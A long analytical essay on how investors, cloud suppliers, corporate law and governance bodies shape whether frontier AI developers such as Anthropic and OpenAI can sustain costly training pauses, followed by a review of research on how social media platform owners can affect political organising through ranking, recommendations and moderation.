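Venture funds have the most influence before they invest, when they can ask for a board seat or set other conditions. They usually have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, which gives them a reason to want a sale or a stock market listing.

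Investors can also have power without votes. The OpenAI directors who fired Altman in 2023 had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft and venture capitalists joined the staff, who held valuable equity, in pressing for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Microsoft had no votes on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, which could have left the board without the staff to run the company. Two of the directors resigned.

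Cloud and chip companies have similar power. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without ordinary voting rights, but Anthropic depends on their computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic also agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. That monthly payment is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

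Many of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A pause in training would free chips for serving customers or for safety research, but Anthropic would still have to pay for them. Anthropic also warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A supplier could use the same leverage to encourage restraint, for example by refusing to provide computing for a large training run unless outside evaluators were present. The supplier would lose sales, and if it also built models, the customer could reasonably suspect it of holding back a competitor.

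An index fund can't sell a company's shares out of disapproval, but it can vote and talk to executives. Because it owns shares in so many companies, it can raise the same concern with several developers at once. A small shareholder can sell, but has too few votes to influence a company without the support of other shareholders.

### Three views of an investor's duty

In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want as much profit as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who spends the owners' money on a social goal is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, which Friedman thought only governments should do. Owners can still give away their own returns.

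Amazon's investment in Anthropic is a useful test of Friedman's view. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of which depends on Anthropic reaching milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a company in the private-share business. On Friedman's view, Amazon's managers should make the investment if it is profitable and leave the danger to the public to legislators. That arrangement works badly if legislators haven't acted, and worse if investors have paid to keep them from acting.

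Friedman's complaint about executives who spend other people's money applies only weakly to Anthropic's executives, because the company told buyers before the listing that its public purpose might reduce their returns. Anyone who bought shares after that warning accepted that a costly pause was possible.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that companies should serve their shareholders but deny that shareholders care only about money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they argue that Friedman's view works only if owners can use their profits to undo the harm the company does, which they often can't. For example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more if a retailer stops selling high-capacity magazines than if they donate the profits from those sales to a gun-control charity. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to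 vote on such choices.

The argument is stronger for AI than for most products, because no donation could undo a catastrophe. Amazon's shareholders might prefer slightly lower profits to an investment whose milestones reward haste, and on this view its managers should find out whether they do. But Hart and Zingales count only shareholders' wishes, weighted by how much each owns. People who are exposed to the risk but own no Amazon shares have no say, so a shareholder vote doesn't resolve the objection that the pace of AI isn't a private matter.

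The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, start from the people a business might harm. They aren't legally binding, and they distinguish three relationships to a harm:

- A company that causes a harm should stop and provide a remedy.
- A company that contributes to a harm should end its contribution, help to remedy the harm, and use its leverage over the others involved.
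- A company that is only linked to a harm, through its products or business relationships, should use its leverage to prevent or reduce it but need not pay for a remedy.

Leverage here means the ability to change what the harmful business does. A company that lacks leverage should try to gain some and, if it can't, consider ending the relationship. The UN human rights office has said the principles also cover minority shareholders.

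Suppose someone used a Claude model with inadequate filters to make a weapon, and people died. The user would have caused the deaths, and Anthropic would probably have contributed to them. Amazon, as a non-voting shareholder, would normally be linked to the deaths. It would come closer to contributing if its milestones had pushed Anthropic to release the model before testing it, or if it kept selling the model through its own cloud service after learning that the filters failed. An index fund would at most be linked to the deaths. Under the principles, companies should also deal first with severe or irreversible harms, so the low probability of a catastrophe would not justify ignoring it.

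These duties, like complicity as philosophers describe it, depend partly on what an investor knows. A fund manager who bought shares in Anthropic's offering has a poor excuse for not knowing the risks, because the prospectus disclosed them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that capability might outpace safety.

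### What company law permits

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, have considerable freedom because courts rarely overrule an informed decision by directors with no personal conflict of interest. Alphabet's board could postpone a model on the grounds that a disaster would damage the company's long-term value. The decision would be harder to defend in court if the board said it was sacrificing that value for humanity. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's controlling owners had adopted to protect their community-minded way of doing business from eBay, a minority shareholder.

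A public benefit corporation removes most of this difficulty. Its directors must consider shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose and the people materially affected by its conduct, and the law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgement would approve it.

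Anthropic's stated purpose gives its board a great deal of discretion. Willison (2026) quotes the company's corporate documents up to 2024, which committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". The board could defend a pause in those terms, or it could defend racing by arguing that humanity benefits if a careful company leads.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million bought about 19,000 shares, which means many investment funds would qualify. Someone harmed by a model could sue over the injury but could not use this duty to challenge the board's decision.

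### The trust after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order a pause or dismiss Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust works through the board, by electing and removing the directors who hold a majority of the seats. Those directors could then replace the chief executive. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. But according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, their appointees have held a board majority only since April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis.

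In 2024 the monitoring project AI Lab Watch warned that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms the company had not fully published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate it. The listing appears to have shifted that power toward the company's founders and employees. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, roughly in proportion to the equity they have pledged to charity.

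Outside investors would therefore struggle to stop a pause that the founders wanted. Making the founders accept a pause they opposed would be harder, because the trust would have to appoint directors willing to confront them, and the founders could appeal to the staff. Employees who have given away much of their equity might side with the trust, but OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

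The trust's power over the board also has a less protective effect, because it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and so exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Once most founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any investor trying to replace them.

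### Whether a costly pause would last

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has clearer authority over safety. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding safety and security matters must put the mission first and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can require safeguards or halt a release. California's attorney general also oversees the foundation's assets and can therefore enforce part of the arrangement.

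OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general may change if the company goes public. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it because the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The overlap between the foundation's board and the company's adds to the doubt that the agreement will stay as it is.

| Company | Who could uphold a costly pause | What might end it |
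|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The founders, or the trust through the board | Staff or lenders; founders and staff could overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The foundation, which can replace the company's directors | Staff and investors, as in 2023, or a looser agreement with the attorneys general |
| Alphabet | The board, with the support of founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold about half the votes | A loss of that support, or pressure from customers and staff |
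| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes | His own change of mind |

In each case a few people could hold out against ordinary shareholders, at least for a while. Critics of founder control usually object to this power. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders have "zero voice", which is a slight overstatement, since they can vote but can't win. Founder control helps restraint when a founder wants to slow down and harms it when investors are more cautious than the founder.

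Even if voting control protects a pause, a shortage of money could still end it. Anthropic has enough cash for a delay of months, but it warned that slow growth could increase the risk of default on its financing agreements. Lenders don't need a vote to demand payment, so they would have more influence over an open-ended pause.

### Selling shares

An investor who objects to racing can sell its shares, but the sale takes no money from the company. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX held about 8% of Anthropic, and its estate sold the stake to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884 million because it needed cash for its creditors. If the estate had sold on moral grounds instead, Anthropic would have had just as much money, and other investors would still have owned the shares.

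Selling can hurt a company indirectly. If enough people refuse to own its shares, the price falls until the remaining investors expect a high enough return to hold them. The company then raises less money for each new share it issues, so its cost of capital rises. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect and found that it depends mainly on how much money the boycotting investors have, how much of the market the boycotted companies make up, and how closely those companies' returns follow those of other shares.

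"The Impact of Impact Investing" estimates that existing campaigns to avoid companies with poor environmental or social records move those companies' cost of capital by well under one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), which is too small to change what they build. The paper also looked at companies whose environmental or social ratings had changed and could not detect any effect on their cost of capital.

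A simplified version of the calculation explains why:

rise in required return ≈ P × T × B/(1 − B) × (1 − ρ²) × V

P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, here 5% a year. T is the boycotted companies' fraction of the market, and B is the fraction of investors' money held by those who boycott them. ρ is the correlation between the boycotted companies' returns and those of other shares. V is the variance of the boycotted companies' returns divided by the market's, so a company whose returns swing three times as widely as the market's has a V of 9. All the inputs below are illustrative.

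| Boycott | T | B | ρ | V | Rise in required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An established industry | 20% | 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 percentage points |
| One AI developer | 1.5% | 10% | 0.6 | 9 | 0.05 percentage points |
| The same developer, with half of all money boycotting | 1.5% | 50% | 0.6 | 9 | 0.43 percentage points |

A boycott affects an AI developer more than an established industry, because the developer's shares are volatile and other shares are a poor substitute. But even if investors with a tenth of all invested money refused to hold the developer's shares, other investors would buy them for an extra return of 0.05 percentage points. That increase would have little effect on a developer hoping to double its revenue within a year.

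The calculation fits shares traded on a stock market better than private funding rounds. Very few investors can promise $50 billion, and fewer can also supply gigawatts of computing. If Amazon refused to join a round, the developer might have to build less or accept worse terms. Small buyers are much easier to replace. Anthropic set its offer price at $83 after seeking $70 to $78, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, so plenty of other people wanted any shares that a cautious investor declined.

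### Voting them instead

Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compared selling shares with voting them in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, companies can pay to stop doing harm, and some investors care about other people while others are purely selfish. If most investors care even a little, voting produces the socially desirable outcome, but selling doesn't. If most are selfish, voting fails, and selling shares or boycotting products works better, though it usually still doesn't achieve that outcome.

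Even slight concern for others can decide how a shareholder votes, because each shareholder bears so little of the cost. Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion and spare the public $10 billion in harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. If their vote decided the matter, they would choose the delay if they gave harm to strangers more than one ten-millionth of the weight they gave their own losses. The same person has only a weak reason to join a boycott by selling their shares, since selling leaves them with a less diversified portfolio and hardly affects the company.

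Most of the differences between frontier developers and the companies in this model make shareholder voting less effective. At Anthropic and Meta, outside shareholders can't win a vote that the founders oppose. Shareholders may also disagree about whether a delay prevents $10 billion of harm or none. And a pause may achieve little if a rival carries on, unlike a factory's filter, which removes that factory's pollution whatever other factories do.

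Index funds are unusually well placed to deal with rivalry between AI developers. A fund that owns Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft loses less than Anthropic does when customers move to the other two, and a disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt it too. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer conditional restraint by all of them. But it also owns the chip makers and cloud companies that profit from the race, and if it helped rivals agree on a slower pace, it could face the same antitrust questions as the developers.

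### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, with about 94 pages of risk factors, the section listing what might hurt investors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company said there that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its intellectual property and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also said that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches.

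Amodei's November essay gave a broader reason for the delay than the prospectus did, since it also mentioned improving the model's alignment. Shareholders who care only about profit could accept the prospectus's reason, because a thief with the weights could copy an expensive product.

Listing a risk also protects a company from shareholders who might later sue it for not disclosing that risk, so Anthropic had a legal reason to describe every possible delay, however unlikely. But the warning makes a real pause easier to defend, because investors who bought shares after it was published can hardly say the pause surprised them.

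Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would adopt its pacing agenda, apart from the embedded evaluators, only if the whole industry did. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to slow recursive self-improvement for everyone. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks it is in an assurance game, but investors should not have expected it to stop on its own.

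### How the market reacted

Before Anthropic's listing, some commentators expected investors to punish restraint. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. After OpenAI's August pause, Heath wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) that it was hard to imagine a listed company doing the same without a strong market reaction.

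On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay about the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, based on the number of shares implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares, and most try to do so near the close. The bank Berenberg estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month (cited in Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*).

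The timing gives this explanation some support. The shares were up by about 7% in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, so more than half of the day's rise came later, as the index funds' deadline approached. But MSCI had announced the change well in advance, and traders who expected the funds to buy could have bought first and pushed the price up earlier. Shares can also fall when a company joins an index. SpaceX's fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

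Anyone who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay. The essay added a January date, the 14-day rule and a proposal for a law that would slow rivals too, and investors may have liked that proposal for the reasons Sacks suspects. Measuring the essay's effect would require comparing the share price movement that day with a normal day's movement, which is hard to estimate because Anthropic had been trading for less than two weeks. The stock also fell below the offer price and recovered in its first fortnight.

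At most, the price is evidence that a delay of about six weeks didn't alarm investors enough to outweigh everything else that happened that day. It can't show that the market rewards restraint, or how the market would respond to a year-long delay or an open-ended pause like the one Heath had in mind.

### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders of large technology companies have voted on AI proposals for several years, mostly requests for reports. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the main US labour federation, asking the company to disclose how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. A similar proposal at Netflix that June received about 43%. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, supported a request for a report on the data Microsoft used to train AI.

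These are high figures for proposals that management opposed, and companies often respond to a large minority vote. But the proposals concerned disclosure, and none asked a company to train or release models more slowly. Such votes are also usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority.

Founder control makes similar proposals harder to pass at companies closer to the frontier. At Anthropic, a proposal the founders opposed would get only about 39% of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it. If 75% of outside shareholders supported it, it would get about 29%. Campaigners there would do better to publish how outside shareholders voted, as they already do at Meta, because the overall result mainly reflects the founders' views.

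The largest fund managers have shown little interest in using their votes this way. In the 2024 season Vanguard, one of the biggest managers of index funds, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies. Fund managers say many proposals are too prescriptive and that they must protect savers' financial interests. A request for outside checks on catastrophic risk fits that duty better than most, since a catastrophe would damage everything the fund owns. Savers who ask their fund to treat such proposals differently may therefore achieve more than by selling.

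### Money spent on AI law

Friedman assumed that governments would set the rules and companies would follow them, but developers and investors also pay to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national AI framework instead of separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress.

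Anthropic has funded the opposing side, announcing in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The same month, *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. All these figures predate most of the campaign for the November elections, so the final totals will be higher.

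Direct lobbying costs less. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though much of that went to issues other than AI.

These are small sums for the companies involved. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so its $20 million gift equalled less than six hours of revenue. A rule that delayed each new model by two or three months could cost a developer billions, so political spending is a cheap way to prevent it. Spending to support such a rule can also be a good investment if the rule would slow rivals as much.

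Opponents of state regulation have a serious argument. Fifty different sets of rules would be expensive for small developers, and safety standards for a technology used nationwide arguably belong in national law. Brockman can fund a campaign against state laws and propose shared limits on superintelligence, as he did in November, without contradicting himself. But until Congress passes a national law, removing state laws leaves developers with fewer enforceable limits. A financier who pays for that outcome can't easily argue that competition leaves developers no choice, since enforceable limits would free them from that pressure.

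Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is easier to reconcile with its public requests for regulation, although its leaked draft bill would also have overridden some state rules. Shareholders may not learn of every such payment, because the US political committees known as super PACs must name their donors but nonprofits such as Public First Action generally don't have to. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it. Investors could ask every developer they invest in to publish its gifts to both kinds of group, along with any draft bills it gives to legislators.

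## What the owner of a platform can do to political organising

People who own no shares in an AI developer can still put pressure on it by organising. Organising means finding people who agree, showing them that many others do too, coordinating an action and raising money. All four steps can be done through a platform, but some depend on it more than others.

A new campaign has few cheap ways other than public feeds to reach strangers who might agree with it. It also relies on feeds to show supporters how many others there are, through signature counts, shared posts and pictures of crowds. Coordination depends less on feeds, because people who have exchanged phone numbers can plan a march in a private chat (often on WhatsApp, which Meta owns along with Facebook). Donations usually go through a separate payment company, but campaigns find many of their donors through posts and adverts.

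Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied how the platforms affected political participation among 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the US election, and the rest to do so for one week. The longer break reduced political participation by 0.17 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.09 on Instagram, both small effects. The decline came mainly from people posting less about politics and signing fewer online petitions. Turnout and donations did not measurably change.

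These results suggest that platforms matter more for visible online support than for voting or giving money. But each participant left the platform individually, while their friends and every campaign stayed. An owner who suppressed a campaign would cut it off from all its supporters at once, and the experiment can't show what effect that would have.

### What an owner controls, and what outsiders can see

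An owner's most powerful tool is probably ranking, the order in which a feed shows posts. An owner could move every post that links to a certain petition down the feed without deleting any. The organisers would see only that fewer people responded, which also happens when a message is dull. An outsider would have to compare many users' feeds from before and after the change to detect it, and would need to know roughly when it happened.

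Owners change rankings without telling the public. Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to make unreliable news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. They also noted that the public doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most of the changes. Meta was trying to limit false claims of voter fraud, but the same tools would work against a political campaign.

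Publishing a ranking system's code helps outsiders audit it a little. X released its code in March 2023, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the system as publicly auditable since then. But the release left out the training data and the numbers the system had learned from it, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly what it published.

Platforms also recommend accounts, groups and posts that a user doesn't follow, which is how many people discover a campaign. In 2024 Meta stopped recommending political posts from unfamiliar accounts on Instagram and Threads unless users asked for them, then reversed the policy in January 2025. Meta announced this policy, but an unannounced limit on one group would be harder to find. Researchers can look for one by setting up automated accounts and recording what the platform suggests. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*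 (2024) did this with 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US election, and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from posts shown to people who didn't follow them.

Rules on advertising are easier to see. Twitter (now X) ran no political adverts in 2020, and a campaign knows when a platform refuses its advert. Uneven enforcement is harder to prove, because public archives normally show only the adverts that ran.

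Losing adverts may not hurt an established campaign much. A research brief from the Cato Institute describes an experiment that replaced all political adverts in some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks in 2020. The researchers detected no significant effect on turnout, political knowledge or donations. Although 46% of the presidential adverts that Facebook participants saw asked for money, they could rule out that the adverts raised more than $2.50 per person. But about 62% of political adverts on Facebook went to people on lists the advertisers already had. A new campaign has no such list, so it may depend on adverts more than a presidential candidate does.

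Removing an account or group is the most visible step an owner can take, because the people who lose it can complain elsewhere. In December 2022 Twitter suspended several journalists who had covered Musk. News organisations reported it within hours, and most of the accounts were back within days. The owner's reason is harder to establish, since a platform can usually cite some rule. A group that loses its page may also lose its only way of contacting its members.

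An owner can make all of this harder to study by restricting researchers' access to data. Researchers notice the restriction immediately, but not what it might be hiding. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less transparent, and that Facebook had not updated the dataset they used since 2022. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Even generous access can depend on the owner's consent. In the 2020 studies, Meta could not block publication and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis, but Meta had to agree to the project first.

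Finally, an owner can post about a campaign, as Musk does to his followers, who numbered more than 200 million in 2024. The public can read his posts but can't see whether the platform gives them special treatment.

### A message that raised turnout

The largest test of whether a platform can get people to act took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided all adult US users who visited the site that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had pressed it and pictures of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message.

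The researchers checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. People who saw a message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points. The version without faces, which also showed how many other users had voted, had no detectable effect, so seeing a few friends take part apparently did more than seeing that many strangers had.

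Voting also spread through close friendships, which made up only 7% of friendships on the site but accounted for all the detectable spread. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, together about 0.14% of the voting-age population. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) reported that close friendships were also important in a second experiment in 2012.

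The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that Facebook could have shown such a message only to people likely to support one party. Each user would have seen an innocent reminder or nothing unusual, so nobody could have detected the targeting from their own feed. An effect of this size would rarely change a result, but it could decide an election as close as the 2000 presidential race in Florida, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

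### Feeds and opinions

Experiments on feeds, such as the Meta studies of 2020, have mostly measured opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. In a third study, summarised by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023), researchers removed posts that other users had reshared.

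Academics ran the experiments on X without the company's help. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared X's ranked and chronological feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) moved posts hostile to political opponents or to democracy up or down people's feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users who had agreed to take part to the ranked or chronological feed in summer 2023, so some had to switch and others kept the feed they already used.

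| Study | People | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | Chronological order | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | About a third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Reshares study (Princeton SPIA) | About 23,000 Facebook users | No reshared posts | 3 months | None detected |
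| *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* | X users | Ranked or chronological order | 1 week | Largely stable |
| *Reranking partisan animosity* | 1,256 X users | More or less hostile content | 10 days | Feelings about opponents moved by over 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | 1,206 X users | From chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
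| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | 3,759 X users | From ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected |

When Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranking on, the share of people who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. People also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president less favourably. They didn't change their party loyalties or become more hostile to the other party.

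Switching the ranking off did not reverse any of this. The ranked feed had led some users to follow conservative activists, and the researchers think the effects lasted because those users went on seeing the activists' posts in a chronological feed. If the same thing happens on Facebook, Guess and colleagues may have found no effect because they removed the ranking after it had shaped people's networks. This explanation is plausible but not established, because people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, and the researchers could adjust only for characteristics they had measured, such as age and education.

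Other differences between the studies could explain the mixed results. X's ranking favoured conservative posts, whereas the effects of a feed that promotes both sides might cancel out. The re-ranking experiment targeted the posts most likely to cause anger, so it may have changed feelings more than a general reordering would. Views on current events may be easier to change than party loyalty, which is closer to what the Meta studies measured. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about the size of the effect on X.

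Some of Gauthier and colleagues' findings are encouraging for organisers. Political activists wrote about 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21% of those in the chronological one, and both liberal and conservative activists gained. But news organisations' share was 11% in the ranked feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one, so a campaign that relied on press coverage would have reached fewer people. An owner who wanted to weaken a campaign would need to stop people from joining it, and none of these experiments tested whether ranking its posts lower does that.

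### Whether X favoured its owner's posts

The most detailed evidence comes from February 2023, about three months after Musk bought Twitter. Milli and colleagues (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023) collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 US users at the same moments. The ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. During the same weeks, the newsletter Platformer alleged that engineers had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied.

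*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these feeds using 376 users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk's posts reached 94 of them in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The US president's account, second in both feeds, reached 74 and 68 respectively. Accounts that Musk replied to or reposted also gained visibility. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for Musk's attention, the accounts' verification status and how provocative their posts were.

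The comparison shows that Musk's posts had exceptional reach, but it doesn't explain why. A system that promotes whatever gets the most reactions might favour him without any special rule. The code that Twitter published a month later contained a label marking whether Musk had written a post, which the company said it used only for measurement. Both analyses use the same two weeks of data.

In a later study of the 2024 election, Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology and Mark Andrejevic compared more than 56,000 posts. They found that after 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for other prominent political accounts. But 13 July was the day of an assassination attempt on Trump, and Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards, so public interest in Musk's posts would have risen anyway. The researchers wrote only that the pattern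 "may indicate an algorithmic shift", The Independent reported.

Audits of political content face a similar problem. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed showed more right-leaning content to users of every political leaning, so users' own preferences don't fully explain the tilt. An earlier study with about two million users, run by Twitter's own staff and outside academics before Musk bought the company, also found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians. The tilt therefore existed before Musk took over, though it may have grown since.

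### Censorship of collective action in China

The best-documented case of interference with organising is in China. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could act, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors concentrated on removing posts about events that might bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies often stayed up. In a later experiment, the three submitted about 1,200 posts of their own to 100 sites and found similar results.

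The finding suggests that someone who fears a movement may tolerate complaints and target the steps that turn them into action. Private companies did much of the deleting in China, so a company is technically able to do it. But there is little reason to expect the same pattern from an American platform owner. The Chinese state fears losing power, can punish any company that leaves a post up, and controls every large domestic platform. It can also learn from criticism which local officials are unpopular. An American owner fears a boycott or a new law, can't remove posts from a rival's service, and earns money when a protest attracts attention. Such an owner might care more about criticism that frightens advertisers than about a march.

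### Capacity, motive and proven use

The experiments show that platforms can change what people see, raise turnout slightly and sometimes shift opinions, but not how far an owner could weaken an organised campaign. Whether an owner wants to weaken a campaign and whether it has done so are further questions, and each needs its own evidence.

A platform owner that also builds AI has mixed motives. It has a reason to reduce the reach of people who want it to stop building AI, but if the suppression came to light, it would give their campaign publicity and might turn legislators against the company. The owner may even welcome a campaign that mainly targets a rival.

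Platform owners have been shown to do much less than they could. Meta changed its ranking during an election, and Twitter suspended journalists who had covered its owner, Elon Musk. Musk's own posts got unusual reach, but whether he ordered this is disputed.

A lack of proof that a platform's owner is suppressing opponents is good evidence that the owner isn't deleting their accounts, but almost no evidence that the owner isn't quietly changing the ranking against them. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of campaigns to delete opponents' accounts would become public within a year, but only 10% of quiet ranking changes would. Someone who initially thought each was as likely to be happening as not should, after a year without reports of either, put the chance of deletions at about 9% and of ranking changes at about 47%.

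### Power that the owner doesn't use

Some philosophers would object to the owner's power even if nobody ever abused it. In the republican tradition, which has nothing to do with the US party, freedom means not living under someone else's unchecked power. Philip Pettit, who revived the idea in *Republicanism* (1997), calls such power domination. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is unfree because the master could do so at any time and need not answer for it. Applied to platforms, the argument runs as follows:

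1. People need to organise in order to influence decisions that affect them, and many can't do so effectively without a few large platforms.
2. The owner of such a platform can reduce a campaign's reach at will, without answering to the people affected.
3. People who depend on someone's goodwill in this way are dominated, even if that person leaves them alone.
4. Therefore this kind of ownership wrongs them even when the owner doesn't use its power.

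If this is right, an owner can't answer the objection by showing that it has never interfered, because organisers may already have softened their message to avoid provoking it. The argument is especially strong when the owner is also the campaign's target, because people who want to restrain the company then need its permission to reach one another.

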